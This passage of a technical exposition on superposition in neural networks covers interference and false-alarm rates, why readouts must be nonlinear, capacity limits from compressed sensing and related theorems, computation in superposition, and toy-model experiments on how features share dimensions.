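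We can then estimate the number of false alarms, which are absent features that the readout reports as present. With k = 10, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the threshold is five standard deviations away. A normal variable exceeds that about 2.9 times in ten million, so the 99,990 absent features produce about 0.03 false alarms per input. With k = 100, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the threshold is only 1.6 standard deviations away. About 5.7% of the absent features exceed it, producing about 5,700 false alarms per input.

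| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | Expected false alarms | Expected missed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.03 | less than 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 1,270 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 5,700 | 6 |

Between the first two rows, the interference grows by a factor of only 1.4, but the number of false alarms grows about 700-fold. At k = 100 the readout marks almost 5,800 features as active, of which 94 are. Raising the threshold to 1 cuts the false alarms to about 78 but misses half of the active features.

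The table assumes that exactly k features are active. If the features are independent and ten are active on average, some inputs have many more. The expected number of false alarms is then about 0.6, compared with 0.03 when exactly ten are active. Roughly 85% of these false alarms come from the 14% or so of inputs with 14 or more active features.

Combinations of features are harder to read than single features. Li and colleagues study readouts that detect when two particular features are both present, for example by adding their two readings and applying a threshold of 1.5. When k = 10 features are active, about a million pairs contain one active feature and one absent one. The summed reading for such a pair is 1 plus the combined interference on both features, which has a standard deviation of about 0.14. This interference pushes about 140 of these pairs over the threshold on each input,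 even though the same code almost never gives a false alarm for a single feature.

Raising the threshold to 1.7 reduces the total to about one error, because only 45 pairs can be missed, while a million can be reported falsely. Pairs that include the same feature share its reading, so, as Li and colleagues show, many errors can occur on a few inputs and none on most.

All these figures are averages over random sets of active features, and some sets are much worse. The largest overlaps in this code are about 0.13, so activating roughly four features chosen for their overlap with an absent feature is enough to push its reading past 0.5. Ten such features would give it a reading of about 1.2, higher than that of a feature that is present. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers can exploit this by constructing inputs that activate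 features in combinations that natural data never produces. The sparsity of the usual inputs gives no protection against inputs chosen to violate it.

### Why the readout has to be nonlinear

When features are independent, the variance of the interference on a feature equals that feature's total squared overlap with the others times the variance of one feature. (A bias can remove the average interference, which is constant.) In the random code, the total squared overlap is about n/m = 100, so the interference has about 100 times the variance of the feature it disturbs, whatever p is.

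| p | Active features on average | Variance of one feature | Variance of the interference | Standard deviation of the interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.25 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Making features rarer doesn't improve this ratio. But a rare feature has a small variance because it is usually zero, and its value is still 1 when it is present, so the interference in the last column should be compared with 1. At p = 0.5 the interference is typically five times as large as an active feature, and at p = 0.0001 it is a tenth as large.

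A linear readout can't take advantage of this change, because it multiplies a reading of 0.1 and a reading of 1 by the same factor. It can't reduce the interference on tens of thousands of absent features without reducing the few real signals by the same proportion. According to Shi and colleagues, when the directions have the minimum total overlap, the best linear readout multiplies every reading by m/n. Here that factor is 0.01, so an active feature's reading falls from 1 to 0.01.

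The total error is then n − m times the variance of one feature, which is the minimum given earlier for linear readouts. A layer could achieve the same error by giving m features their own orthogonal directions and using the average as the estimate for each of the others. Elhage and colleagues likewise note that their linear model never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

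A threshold treats small and large readings differently. One can subtract 0.5 from each reading, apply a ReLU and double the result, which is essentially the readout that Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse. An absent feature with a reading of 0.1 becomes exactly zero, and a present feature with a reading of 1 stays at 1. This also doubles the interference on present features, so a reading of 1.1 becomes 1.2. The extra error matters little when few features are active.

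| Readout | Total squared error, 10 active | Total squared error, 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| The readings themselves | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Always report zero | 10 | 100 |
| Best linear readout | 9.9 | 99 |
| Subtract 0.5, apply a ReLU, double | 0.4 | 780 |

With ten active features, the nonlinear readout removes about 96% of the error left by the best linear readout. With 100, it does worse than simply treating every feature as absent. This code therefore requires both nonlinearity and sparsity. A threshold can separate signal from interference only if there is a gap between them, and that gap exists only while few features are active.

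The gap also depends on the values of the active features, so strong features can be readable in a layer where weak ones are effectively missing. A feature with value 0.3 is still three standard deviations above zero when ten others are active with value 1, but the threshold of 0.5 removes it along with the interference. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 would usually catch it, but would also produce more than 2,000 false alarms per input.

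Prieto and colleagues point out that treating interference as noise also assumes that features are at most weakly correlated, because interference between correlated features can reinforce the signal.

### Why p alone doesn't settle it

Superposition can fail even when each feature is active on only one input in a hundred, if the layer represents enough features. With a million features, 10,000 are active on average. If their directions are random in 1,000 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about 3.2, which is too large for an active feature with value 1 to be detected reliably. With 2,000 features and the same activation probability of 0.01, only 20 are active on average, the standard deviation is 0.14, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about 0.4 false alarms per input.

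The interference depends on k/m, the ratio of active features to dimensions. With 100 active features instead of ten, the layer in the example needs 10,000 dimensions instead of 1,000 to keep the expected number of false alarms at 0.03. Adding features that are almost always absent requires far fewer extra dimensions, because each one only adds another chance of a false alarm. Going from 100,000 features to a million, with ten still active, raises the requirement to about 1,180 dimensions. Recovery theorems quantify this trade-off between k, m and the total number of features, n.

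If p stays fixed, however, adding features also adds active ones. Elhage and colleagues work out the consequence from results in compressed sensing. When k is proportional to np, the number of dimensions must grow at least in proportion to

n × p × log(1/p).

For a given p, a layer can therefore hold at most a fixed multiple of m features, and the multiple is larger when p is smaller. The formula can be interpreted in terms of information. The logarithm measures how surprising it is to find a particular feature active, and np is the average number of features active on an input.

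The rule about k/m doesn't apply to codes that confine interference to small groups of features. Suppose 2,000 features form 1,000 opposite pairs, each with its own dimension. A feature can then suffer interference only from its partner, so the error is 2p² per pair, however many features are active elsewhere. At p = 0.01, an average of 20 features are active, but any pair has both members active in only about one input in ten. Interference in this code therefore depends on p rather than k/m, but the code can hold at most two features per dimension.

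### Counting bits

The limits so far depend on particular readouts, but counting the possible inputs gives a limit that applies to every readout, including ones no network could plausibly carry out. Naming one of a million on–off features takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits, so naming 20 takes about 399. Their order doesn't matter, which saves log₂ 20!, or about 61 bits. If any 20 of the features can be active, the activation vector therefore has to carry about 338 bits to identify them.

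If any combination of a million features can be active, there are 2^1,000,000 possibilities and the vector has to carry a million bits. If the features are independent and each is active with probability 0.01, the vector has to carry about 81,000 bits.

How much a layer can carry depends on its precision. Shi and colleagues consider m values that each lie between −R and R, where the next layer can distinguish two values only if they differ by at least δ. The layer then has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states, so it carries at most

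m × log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

With R = 1 and δ = 0.1, each neuron has 21 distinguishable values and carries about 4.4 bits, so 1,000 neurons carry about 4,400 bits. That is more than enough to specify which 20 of a million features are active, but far too little for a million independent features that are each active with probability p = 0.01, which need more than 18,000 neurons at this precision. It is also far too little for a million features that can be active in any combination.

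A simple readout can fail even when the neurons can carry enough bits. By this count, 77 neurons could carry the 338 bits, but with random directions and a threshold of 0.5, keeping the false alarms at 0.03 takes about 2,400 dimensions, roughly 30 times as many.

### Storing everything in one number

With unlimited precision, one neuron could store any number of features, sparse or not, if their weights were 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in the earlier code for four features. The argument that superposition needs sparsity therefore depends on neurons having finite precision and on the next layer reading them with a simple operation, such as a weighted sum followed by a threshold.

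Elhage and colleagues describe a scheme that drops the second premise. It packs two numbers x and y, each at least 0 and below 1, into a single number t by rounding Zx down to a whole number, adding y and dividing by Z. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.82, rounding 3.7 down gives 3, so t = 3.82/10 = 0.382. The first decimal digit of t gives x as 0.3, and the remaining digits give y as 0.82. The two numbers share the precision of t, and neither has to be sparse.

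The rounding step is discontinuous, so a network would have to approximate it with steep slopes. Even so, Elhage and colleagues found that a rough version of the scheme with Z = 3 had lower error on dense values of x and y than keeping only one of the numbers or storing their average. They still think models are unlikely to use such schemes widely.

Reading the packed number takes more precision as well as more computation. An error of 0.01 in t becomes an error of 0.1 in y, and the error can be much larger near a boundary. If t changes from 0.399 to 0.401, the reading of y drops from 0.99 to 0.01.

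Sparsity would still be unnecessary if finite precision were the only limit. If each neuron reliably held 16 bits, it could store 16 on–off features in any combination, so 1,000 neurons could store 16,000 features, even if half of them were active on every input. But the network would need more complex readouts because, as in the code for four features, no single threshold could read the feature with the smallest weight.

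## How many features can be active at once

An m-dimensional layer has room for only m orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. This fact is usually called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, after the two mathematicians who proved in 1984 that a set of points can be mapped into far fewer dimensions while roughly preserving the distances between them. Garg and colleagues prove the version for directions by choosing the directions at random. Each direction has m entries, and each entry is 1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability. The dot product of two such directions is an average of m random signs, and the probability that it exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). Among n directions there are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair exceeds μ is at most n²e^(−mμ²/2).

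With 10,000 dimensions and μ = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^(−50), so if seven billion directions are chosen at random, there is a better than 99% chance that every pair overlaps by less than 0.1. With twice as many dimensions, the same is true of about 5 × 10²⁰ directions.

The lemma is about pairs of directions, but an activation vector is a sum of several, so the lemma doesn't show that the layer can use seven billion features. Shi and colleagues warn that keeping every pair well separated doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the sums. If ten active features each overlap an absent feature by just under 0.1, the absent feature's reading is almost 1, as if it were present.

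Even a better readout can't always recover the active features. In ten dimensions, eleven directions can have pairwise dot products of only −0.1 and still sum to zero, as three directions at 120 degrees do in a plane. If all eleven features are active with equal values, they cancel, and no readout can distinguish that from none being active.

How many features can be active at once depends on what the readout may compute, which inputs it must handle and how much error is acceptable. Published limits range from roughly √m to nearly m, mostly because they assume different things about these three factors.

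### Recovery by optimisation

The most generous limit comes from compressed sensing. In 2006, Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others showed that if m is of order k log(n/k), there are feature directions that allow exact recovery of every list of values with at most k nonzero entries. The readout method, basis pursuit, finds the list f′ with the smallest total size, |f′₁| + |f′₂| + … + |f′ₙ|, among all those that would produce the observed activation vector h, so that Wf′ = h.

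With three directions at 120 degrees in a plane, adding the same amount t to all three values leaves h unchanged. If the true values are 1, 0 and 0, the candidates are therefore (1 + t, t, t). Their total size is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit finds the right answer. It fails if the true values are 1, 0.4 and 0, because (0.6, 0, −0.4) produces the same h with a total size of 1 instead of 1.4. Forbidding negative values would rule out this wrong answer.

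Finding the list with the fewest nonzero values generally means trying an enormous number of combinations. Minimising the total size of the values is much easier, and under the right conditions it gives the same list.

A readout needs at least 2k dimensions to recover every list with k nonzero values. Two such lists can differ in 2k places, so if some set of 2k directions were linearly dependent, two different lists would have the same activation vector. Every set of 2k directions must therefore be linearly independent, which requires at least 2k dimensions.

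The extra logarithm in k log(n/k) allows for small errors in h. A common requirement is restricted isometry, which means that multiplying by W roughly preserves the length of every list with at most 2k nonzero values. In one version of the theorem, cited in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026), the squared length may change by at most about 41%. Basis pursuit then recovers the values exactly if there is no noise, and otherwise with an error proportional to the noise. Random directions very probably meet the requirement when m is a large enough multiple of k log(n/k). The eleven directions that add up to zero don't meet it for k = 6, because eleven equal values give a vector of length zero.

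A neuron in the next layer can't carry out basis pursuit, because it only computes one weighted sum and applies an activation function. Several layers together might carry out a similar method, such as matching pursuit, which repeatedly finds the feature with the strongest reading and subtracts its contribution from h. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, can carry out a related step-by-step method, but calls the link between this theory and real language models speculative.

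Vompa also tested repeated steps in sparse autoencoders that could use at most 32 entries at a time. When a one-step autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the activations in one layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, the model's prediction loss rose by 0.100. With 32 steps of matching pursuit, the loss rose by only 0.041, but with a method that corrected all the entries together in each of 16 steps, it rose by 0.132. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large values in the activations, which matching pursuit removes first. The experiment shows that extra steps can give a better reconstruction, but it doesn't show that the entries are the model's own features.

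### One weighted sum for each feature

Garg and colleagues asked what happens if the readout has to be linear. Each feature i has one readout vector, vᵢ, and the reading vᵢ · h must be within ε of the true value. This must hold for every feature and for every input that has at most k nonzero values, all between −1 and 1. They proved that a number of dimensions of order

k² log n / ε²

is enough. They also proved that, for a fixed ε, no choice of directions and readout vectors works with fewer than order

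(k² / log k) × log(n/k)

dimensions. Apart from logarithms, doubling the number of active features therefore takes four times as many dimensions, instead of twice as many with basis pursuit.

The first proof builds on the coin-toss directions. It uses each feature's own direction as its readout vector and requires every pair of directions to overlap by less than ε/k. At most k features interfere with any reading, and each contributes less than ε/k, so the total error is less than ε. Substituting μ = ε/k into the earlier calculation shows that a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n / ε² is enough. For ten active features out of a million and a tolerance of 0.5, about 22,000 dimensions are guaranteed to be enough.

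The second proof has to cover every possible choice of directions and readout vectors.

1. When feature i is active alone with value 1, its reading must be within ε of 1, so vᵢ · wᵢ must be greater than 1 − ε.
2. Suppose vᵢ has a dot product larger than ε/k in size with the directions of 2k other features. At least k of these dot products have the same sign. Activating those k features together moves the reading of the absent feature i by more than ε, which breaks the guarantee.
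3. Put every dot product vᵢ · wⱼ into a table with n rows and n columns. Since the vectors have only m entries, at most m rows of the table are linearly independent. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on its diagonal and only tiny entries elsewhere must have many independent rows. If m is too small, the table therefore has an entry larger than ε/k away from the diagonal.
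4. The same argument applies to any group of n/(4k + 1) features, so every group of that size contains an interfering pair.
5. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and lines, then implies that there are at least 2kn interfering pairs in total. With n readout vectors, at least one must interfere with 2k features, which step 2 rules out.

The second proof applies only when k is small compared with n. With a million features and a tolerance of 0.5, it covers up to 36 active features.

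Garg and colleagues show that nearly all the feature directions can point almost the same way and still be readable. So although it would have been easier to prove only that some directions must overlap, that wouldn't have been enough. For example, the feature directions could be cᵢ + 3a and the readout vectors cᵢ + 3b, where the cᵢ, a and b are unit vectors that are all nearly orthogonal to one another. Any two feature directions then have a dot product of about 0.9 after scaling to length 1, because they share the large component 3a. But the readout vectors are nearly orthogonal to a, so the interference remains small.

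In this example, each feature's direction is also almost orthogonal to its own readout vector, with a scaled dot product of about 0.1. So if a researcher finds two different vectors for one concept, one that predicts it and one that produces it, both may be correct. This arrangement depends on long vectors. If both kinds of vector must have lengths close to 1 and the readings must be accurate, each feature's two vectors are nearly the same and different features are nearly orthogonal.

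### Adding a bias and a ReLU

Garg and colleagues show that a neuron's bias and activation function don't get around the quadratic limit if the readout must work on every input. Suppose that features are on or off and that the ReLU's output must be positive exactly when the feature is present. The output is positive when the weighted sum is above a threshold, so the neuron has to separate the same activation vectors as a linear readout with a threshold.

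The previous proof then needs only small changes. We scale each readout vector so that its own feature contributes 1. The threshold must be below 1, or the neuron would stay off when its feature is active alone, and at least 0, or the neuron would turn on when nothing is active. If too many overlaps are larger than about 1/k, some group of active features can either push an absent feature's reading above 1 or pull a present feature's reading below 0. The required number of dimensions is again of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), as long as k is less than √n. Any activation function that always increases with its input leads to the same limit, because it preserves the order of the readings.

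The ReLU's large benefit when few features are active was a reduction in average squared error, so it doesn't contradict this result. If an absent feature has a higher reading than a present one on some input, applying the same increasing function to both readings can't correct their order.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied the same kind of readout, ReLU(WᵀWf + b). Features are on or off, each feature's own direction serves as its readout vector, and the readout succeeds if its outputs are positive for exactly the active features. They give an exact test of whether some bias works for all inputs with up to k active features. If every direction has length 1, such a bias exists exactly when, for every feature, the k largest positive overlaps with other features and the sizes of the k − 1 most negative ones add up to less than 1.

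When feature i is absent, its highest possible reading is the sum of the k largest positive overlaps between its direction and those of other features. When it is present, its lowest possible reading is 1 minus the total size of the k − 1 most negative overlaps. A threshold can separate the two cases only if the highest reading when absent is below the lowest reading when present. This can be checked for a given set of directions by sorting the overlaps, whereas the conditions for compressed sensing are hard to verify.

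The test is especially simple for an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions in which all pairs have the same overlap in magnitude, μ, and μ is as small as possible. An example is three directions at 120 degrees. If a feature has enough overlaps of both signs, the total in the test is (2k − 1)μ. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that this total gives the exact limit on k for every such frame with more than m + 1 directions. Since μ is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m, k can be about √m/2. For directions with random normal entries, they prove a weaker guarantee, of order √(m / log n) active features.

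### Random inputs and worst-case inputs

An example from Ivanitskiy and colleagues shows how different ordinary and worst-case inputs can be. The code has 50 features in 25 dimensions, and every pair overlaps by 1/7. The exact limit is three active features, because with four, (2 × 4 − 1)/7 equals 1 and it has to be below 1. Some inputs with four active features must therefore fail. Yet on one input with six active features, the readout identifies all six and reports no others, because the overlaps partly cancel.

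For random inputs, they assume that each feature is active independently with probability p. The bias is −1/2 minus the average interference. After this correction, feature i's total is

(fᵢ − 1/2) + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)(fⱼ − p),

where the sum covers the other features. The readout is right whenever the sum is smaller than 1/2 in size. Its terms are independent and average zero, so a standard inequality limits the chance that they add up to something large. If the directions have the minimum total squared overlap and no pair overlaps much, the readout identifies every active feature with high probability for up to order m / log n active features on average. This guarantee concerns only which features are active. Requiring their recovered values to be within 0.1 as well makes the main term of the formula a hundred times smaller.

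Vompa reaches the same growth rate for linear readouts in a different way. Choose any set of k features first, then draw the directions at random. If there is no noise and the values lie between −1 and 1, every reading is within ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

m ≥ (2k / ε²) × ln(2n / δ).

The number of dimensions therefore grows in proportion to k instead of k². Noise uses up part of the tolerance ε, and reserving half of ε for it makes the required m four times as large. Vompa notes that this growth rate matches earlier theory for hyperdimensional computing, another name for vector symbolic architectures.

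Vompa simulated up to 24 active features out of 4,096 in 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each setting. A calculation that treats interference as normally distributed closely matched the failure rate when failures were rare, while the theorem is more conservative. The comparison left out settings with fewer than 100 failures, so it covers failure rates only down to 0.25%. The features in each input were chosen at random, which is the case the theorem handles best.

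The worst-case and random-input results are consistent because overlaps add up differently in the two cases. With random directions, the interference from k active features is typically about √(k/m), which stays well below 1/2 as long as k is a small share of m. If the k overlaps all have the same sign, they can't cancel, and their sum is about k/√m, which stays below 1/2 only if k is below √m/2. The logarithm of n is needed because any of the many absent features can cause a false alarm.

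With a million features in random directions in 10,000 dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, activating the twelve features that overlap most with a typical absent feature would push that feature's reading past the threshold. But that set is one of about 2 × 10⁶³ possible sets of twelve. In a randomly chosen set, the interference on an absent feature has a standard deviation of about 0.035, so the threshold is more than fourteen standard deviations away. Under the normal approximation, about 80 randomly chosen features can be active at once if at most 1% of inputs may produce an error.

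Vompa's theorem applies to a set of features chosen before the directions are drawn at random. For any such set, most random choices of directions work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one choice works for every set. Averaged over the choice of directions, errors occur on at most a share δ of inputs, provided that the inputs are independent of the directions. This condition is doubtful in a trained network, because training fits the directions to the inputs. The result could be better or worse than for random directions.

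### The limits for a large layer

The table below shows the growth rates for 10,000 dimensions and a million features, with natural logarithms and every unknown constant set to 1. The last column therefore gives only orders of magnitude.

| Readout and required result | Inputs | Growth rate | Active features, k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, exact values | Every set of k features | m ~ k log(n/k) | 1,500 |
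| Linear, every value within ε, enough dimensions | Every set of k features | m ~ k² log n | 30 |
| Linear, every value within ε, necessary dimensions | Every set of k features | m ~ (k²/log k) log(n/k) | 70 |
| ReLU on an equiangular tight frame, correct active set | Every set of k features | k ~ √m | 100 |
| ReLU on directions with low overlap, correct active set | Random sets | k ~ m/log n | 700 |
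| Linear with random directions, every value within ε | A set chosen before the directions | m ~ k log n | 700 |

Constants can change these numbers greatly. With a tolerance of 0.5, Garg and colleagues' explicit construction guarantees only six active features on every input, although the rate in the second row suggests 30. Vompa's formula gives 65 with 99% probability, where the rate suggests 700. Most random codes can handle more than six, because the proof allows for an input on which the largest overlap between any two features occurs k times.

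No equiangular tight frame exists at this size. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that 1/μ must be an odd whole number when n is neither m + 1 nor 2m, but here it would be about 100.5. If such a frame did exist, the exact formula would give 50 active features on every input.

The explicit guarantee for random inputs is hardly better at this size. With the smallest possible overlaps and a failure probability of 1%, it allows an average of about 49 active features. For directions drawn at random it gives no guarantee, because their largest overlap is about 0.07 and the formula requires it to be below 0.04. The difference in growth rates shows only in larger layers. With a million dimensions and a hundred million features, the formulas allow about 5,100 active features for random inputs and 500 if the guarantee must hold for every input.

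### Computing with features in superposition

These limits concern reading features that a layer already stores. A network also has to combine them into new ones, and Garg and colleagues point out that a next layer with m neurons can apply only m readouts at once. If a million features are readable from 10,000 dimensions, a next layer of 10,000 neurons is too small for each feature to have its own neuron, so computing with all of them requires using the same neurons for many features.

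*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that determine, for every pair of n on–off features, whether both are present. This is called the AND of the pair. One ReLU neuron can compute it for a single pair by adding the two features and subtracting 1. At one neuron per pair, a thousand features require 499,500 neurons.

Their alternative connects every neuron to a random selection of features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active when at least two of its features are. Averaging the values of all the neurons connected to both features in a pair reads out the AND of that pair. If both features are present, each of these neurons has a value of at least 1. Otherwise, a neuron is active only if it happens to be connected to other active features.

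Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each feature connects to each neuron with probability 0.05. A pair of features then shares about 25 neurons. With four active features, the average reading across those neurons is 1.1 if both features in the pair are active, 0.15 if one is, and 0.01 if neither is. A threshold of 0.5 usually separates the first case from the others, because accidental coincidences are rare when so few features are active. With 40 active features, the average reading is about 1.1 even when neither feature in the pair is active, the same as when both are active and only four features are active in total.

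For a fixed k, Hänni and colleagues show that the number of neurons needs to grow only as (log n)⁸/ε², where ε is the largest acceptable error. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair of features would take 500 billion. The saving is therefore modest even before dividing by ε², and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives more neurons than one per pair unless its unknown constant is small.

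In that construction, each feature has its own input. If the features are instead in superposition, the network can first approximate them with linear readouts, whose weights combine with those of the next layer. The theorem then gives a width of order √n/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives the weaker rate of n^(2/3).) This works only if the inputs can be read to within a small error. Hänni and colleagues show that even when a threshold can separate each of two features, there may be no single layer of ReLU neurons that makes their AND separable, because the gap between "present" and "absent" can be arbitrarily small.

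A sufficiently wide layer with random weights provably makes the AND of every pair of features readable. The readout for a pair adds the outputs of the neurons to which both features contribute with the same sign and subtracts the outputs of the rest. This works because, when both features are present, contributions of the same sign make a neuron's input vary more widely, which raises its average output after the ReLU. So finding "red and square" in a layer with a probe isn't good evidence that the network learned to compute it during training.

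Small errors would build up from layer to layer in a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the feature values between steps. They conclude that a network of width m can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about m^1.5. At this rate, 10,000 neurons per layer would be enough for a circuit with a million values per layer. But Shi and colleagues give the required width as n^(2/3)k², where n is the number of values per layer and k is the number active at once. With ten active values, the required width would rise to a million neurons and the saving would disappear. They also note that the supporting argument is a proof sketch and allows failure on a negligible share of inputs.

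Micah Adler and Nir Shavit proved a stricter limit in 2024. They considered a network whose weights determine which ANDs it computes and the order in which it outputs them. According to Shi and colleagues, a network with a fixed number of layers, m neurons in each layer and a fixed number of bits per weight can handle every such task only if the number of outputs is at most of order m²/log m. This is far below the exponential number of features that one of these layers could store.

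The basic reason is the number of different networks needed. There are N! ways to order N outputs, and each ordering needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(N!) bits, or roughly N log₂ N. A 10,000-by-10,000 table of 16-bit weights contains 1.6 billion bits, enough to specify the order of about 65 million outputs. Adler and Shavit's proof also covers networks that make errors on a limited share of selected inputs.

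Their construction comes close to this limit, computing any such list of ANDs exactly with a width of about √N log N, but it works for at most two active features. Shi and colleagues report that for larger numbers of active features, k, the resources it needs grow by a factor of order k2^k log n, where k2^k is already 10,240 at k = 10.

Shi and colleagues stress that Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and that a particular task can take far fewer neurons. Computing all pairs of n features, for example, gives about n²/2 outputs, but Hänni and colleagues' network does it with a width of √n, far below the square root of the number of outputs. The limit doesn't rule this out, because computing all pairs is one fixed task and the network doesn't have to store which pairs to compute or in what order.

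## What small trained networks do as features become rarer

A network can benefit from a good code only if training finds it. Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces superposition in networks small enough to inspect completely, and the current account of the subject comes from those experiments.

They used artificial data so that they would know the features in advance. Each input is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, h = Wf, and then tries to reconstruct it as

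f′ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

Training adjusts W and b, which contains one bias per feature, to reduce the average of

Σ Iᵢ(fᵢ − f′ᵢ)²,

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In a real network some features help with the task more than others. For example, a floppy-ear detector is worth a lot to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

As a control, they trained the same network without the ReLU. Up to a constant factor, its loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

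Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's direction and the last sum covers all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out, and the second is the cost of interference. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension with weights a and b. The formula then comes to 1 + (1 − a² − b²)², which is lowest whenever a² + b² = 1. Giving the whole dimension to one feature is as good as any way of sharing it. If one feature is more important, the best choice is to give it everything. The linear network therefore represents the m most important features, however rare they are.

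### Five features in two dimensions

With the ReLU, the result depends on p. In the smallest demonstration, five features of different importance had to fit into two dimensions.

| p | What the trained network did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Put the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three |
| 0.2 | Put the four most important features in two opposite pairs and dropped the fifth |
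| 0.1 | Represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon |

When one feature in the pentagon is active with value 1, its two neighbours each get a reading of 0.31 and the other two each get −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative readings but not the positive ones, which leaves an error that opposite pairs don't have. For five equally important features with directions of length 1 and no bias, the loss is about 0.32p when p is small, barely less than the 0.33p from dropping one feature and storing the rest as pairs. If the directions have a length of 1.14 and the bias is −0.25, the loss falls to about 0.08p. The trained networks learned a similar solution, with slightly negative biases and slightly longer directions to compensate.

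Larger networks behaved in much the same way. One test used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 70% as important as the one before it. At p = 1, the network with the ReLU represented the five most important features, as the linear one did. As p fell, the less important features were the first to share dimensions, in opposite pairs, while the most important kept dimensions of their own. At the lowest values of p, every feature shared a dimension with others. A run with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed the same pattern.

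In these networks the middle layer has no activation function, so nothing encourages features to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on the middle layer, using ten features and five neurons. When p was at least about 0.5, each neuron represented one feature. Between about 0.2 and 0.5, three neurons still had one feature each, and the other two shared three features. At p = 0.04 and below, every feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs, enough for all ten features.

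A weakness of this version is that the task doesn't require a ReLU in the middle layer. If the network can set biases there, it makes them positive so that the neurons behave linearly. Neurons in these networks do change from single-purpose to polysemantic, but the exact codes may depend on an awkward constraint.

### Dropped, shared or given a dimension

In all these runs, the network drops a feature, gives it a dimension of its own, or makes it share one with other features. To find out what determines the outcome, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They kept the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied p for both from 1 to 0.01. They coloured a chart by what happened to the second feature and called it a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

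They also calculated the chart by comparing three fixed codes: one that keeps only the first feature, one that keeps only the second, and one that stores both in opposite directions. To find the main boundary, let the second feature have importance r, no greater than 1.

1. If the network drops the second feature, its bias can supply the feature's average value. The remaining error is the variance, p/3 − p²/4, so the cost is r(p/3 − p²/4).
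2. The opposite pair makes errors only when both features are active. The reading for the larger value is then too low by the smaller value, and the reading for the smaller value is zero.
3. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the cost is (1 + r)p²/6.
4. Sharing is cheaper when p is below 4r/(2 + 5r).

The boundary is at p = 0.57 for equally important features and at p = 0.16 for r = 0.1. A feature that matters little therefore has to be much rarer before it's worth interfering with the other feature to keep it.

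At the boundary the two codes have the same loss, so the lowest possible loss changes continuously, but the weights of the best code jump from 1 and 0 to 1 and −1. Physicists call this a first-order phase change. The trained networks showed similarly sharp boundaries.

With three features in two dimensions, an opposite pair can either include the third feature or leave it out. If the third feature is less important than the others, it is better to pair it with one of them. If it is more important, it should get its own dimension and the other two should form the pair. The calculated chart for this case omits the triangle, although a triangle had the lowest error of the three simple codes for on–off features when p was below 1/3.

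Comparing a few fixed codes can miss better ones. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact average loss for two features in one dimension, without biases. Such averages are awkward to calculate because the ReLU behaves differently on either side of zero. McGrath integrated only over the inputs for which the ReLU's argument is positive, which gave a formula that holds for every pair of weights.

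Many of the best weights resembled one of the fixed codes but weren't identical to it. They also shifted smoothly as p changed, which explains why part of the boundary in the trained networks looked blurred. The calculation also produced the confused-feature regime, in which both features have the same direction.

The average errors for equally important features suggest where that regime comes from:

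| Code, without biases | Average total error |
|---|---|
| Drop one feature | p/3 |
| Opposite pair, weights 1 and −1 | p²/3 |
| Confused features, both weights 0.71 | p/3 − p²/4 |

The confused code always has a lower error than dropping a feature, and it has a lower error than this opposite pair when p is above 4/7. But its error equals that of dropping one feature and letting a bias supply the average, so it does better than dropping only because the calculation leaves out biases. McGrath also found that the change between the confused and opposite codes appears abrupt.

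### Fractions of a dimension

Sharing comes in degrees, so Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σ (ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is the direction wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum covers all features, including i itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has a dimensionality of 1. A dropped feature gets 0. For directions of length 1, the common arrangements give:

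- **Opposite pair:** the squared dot products are 1 and 1, so D = 1/2.
- **Triangle:** they are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so D = 1/1.5 = 2/3.
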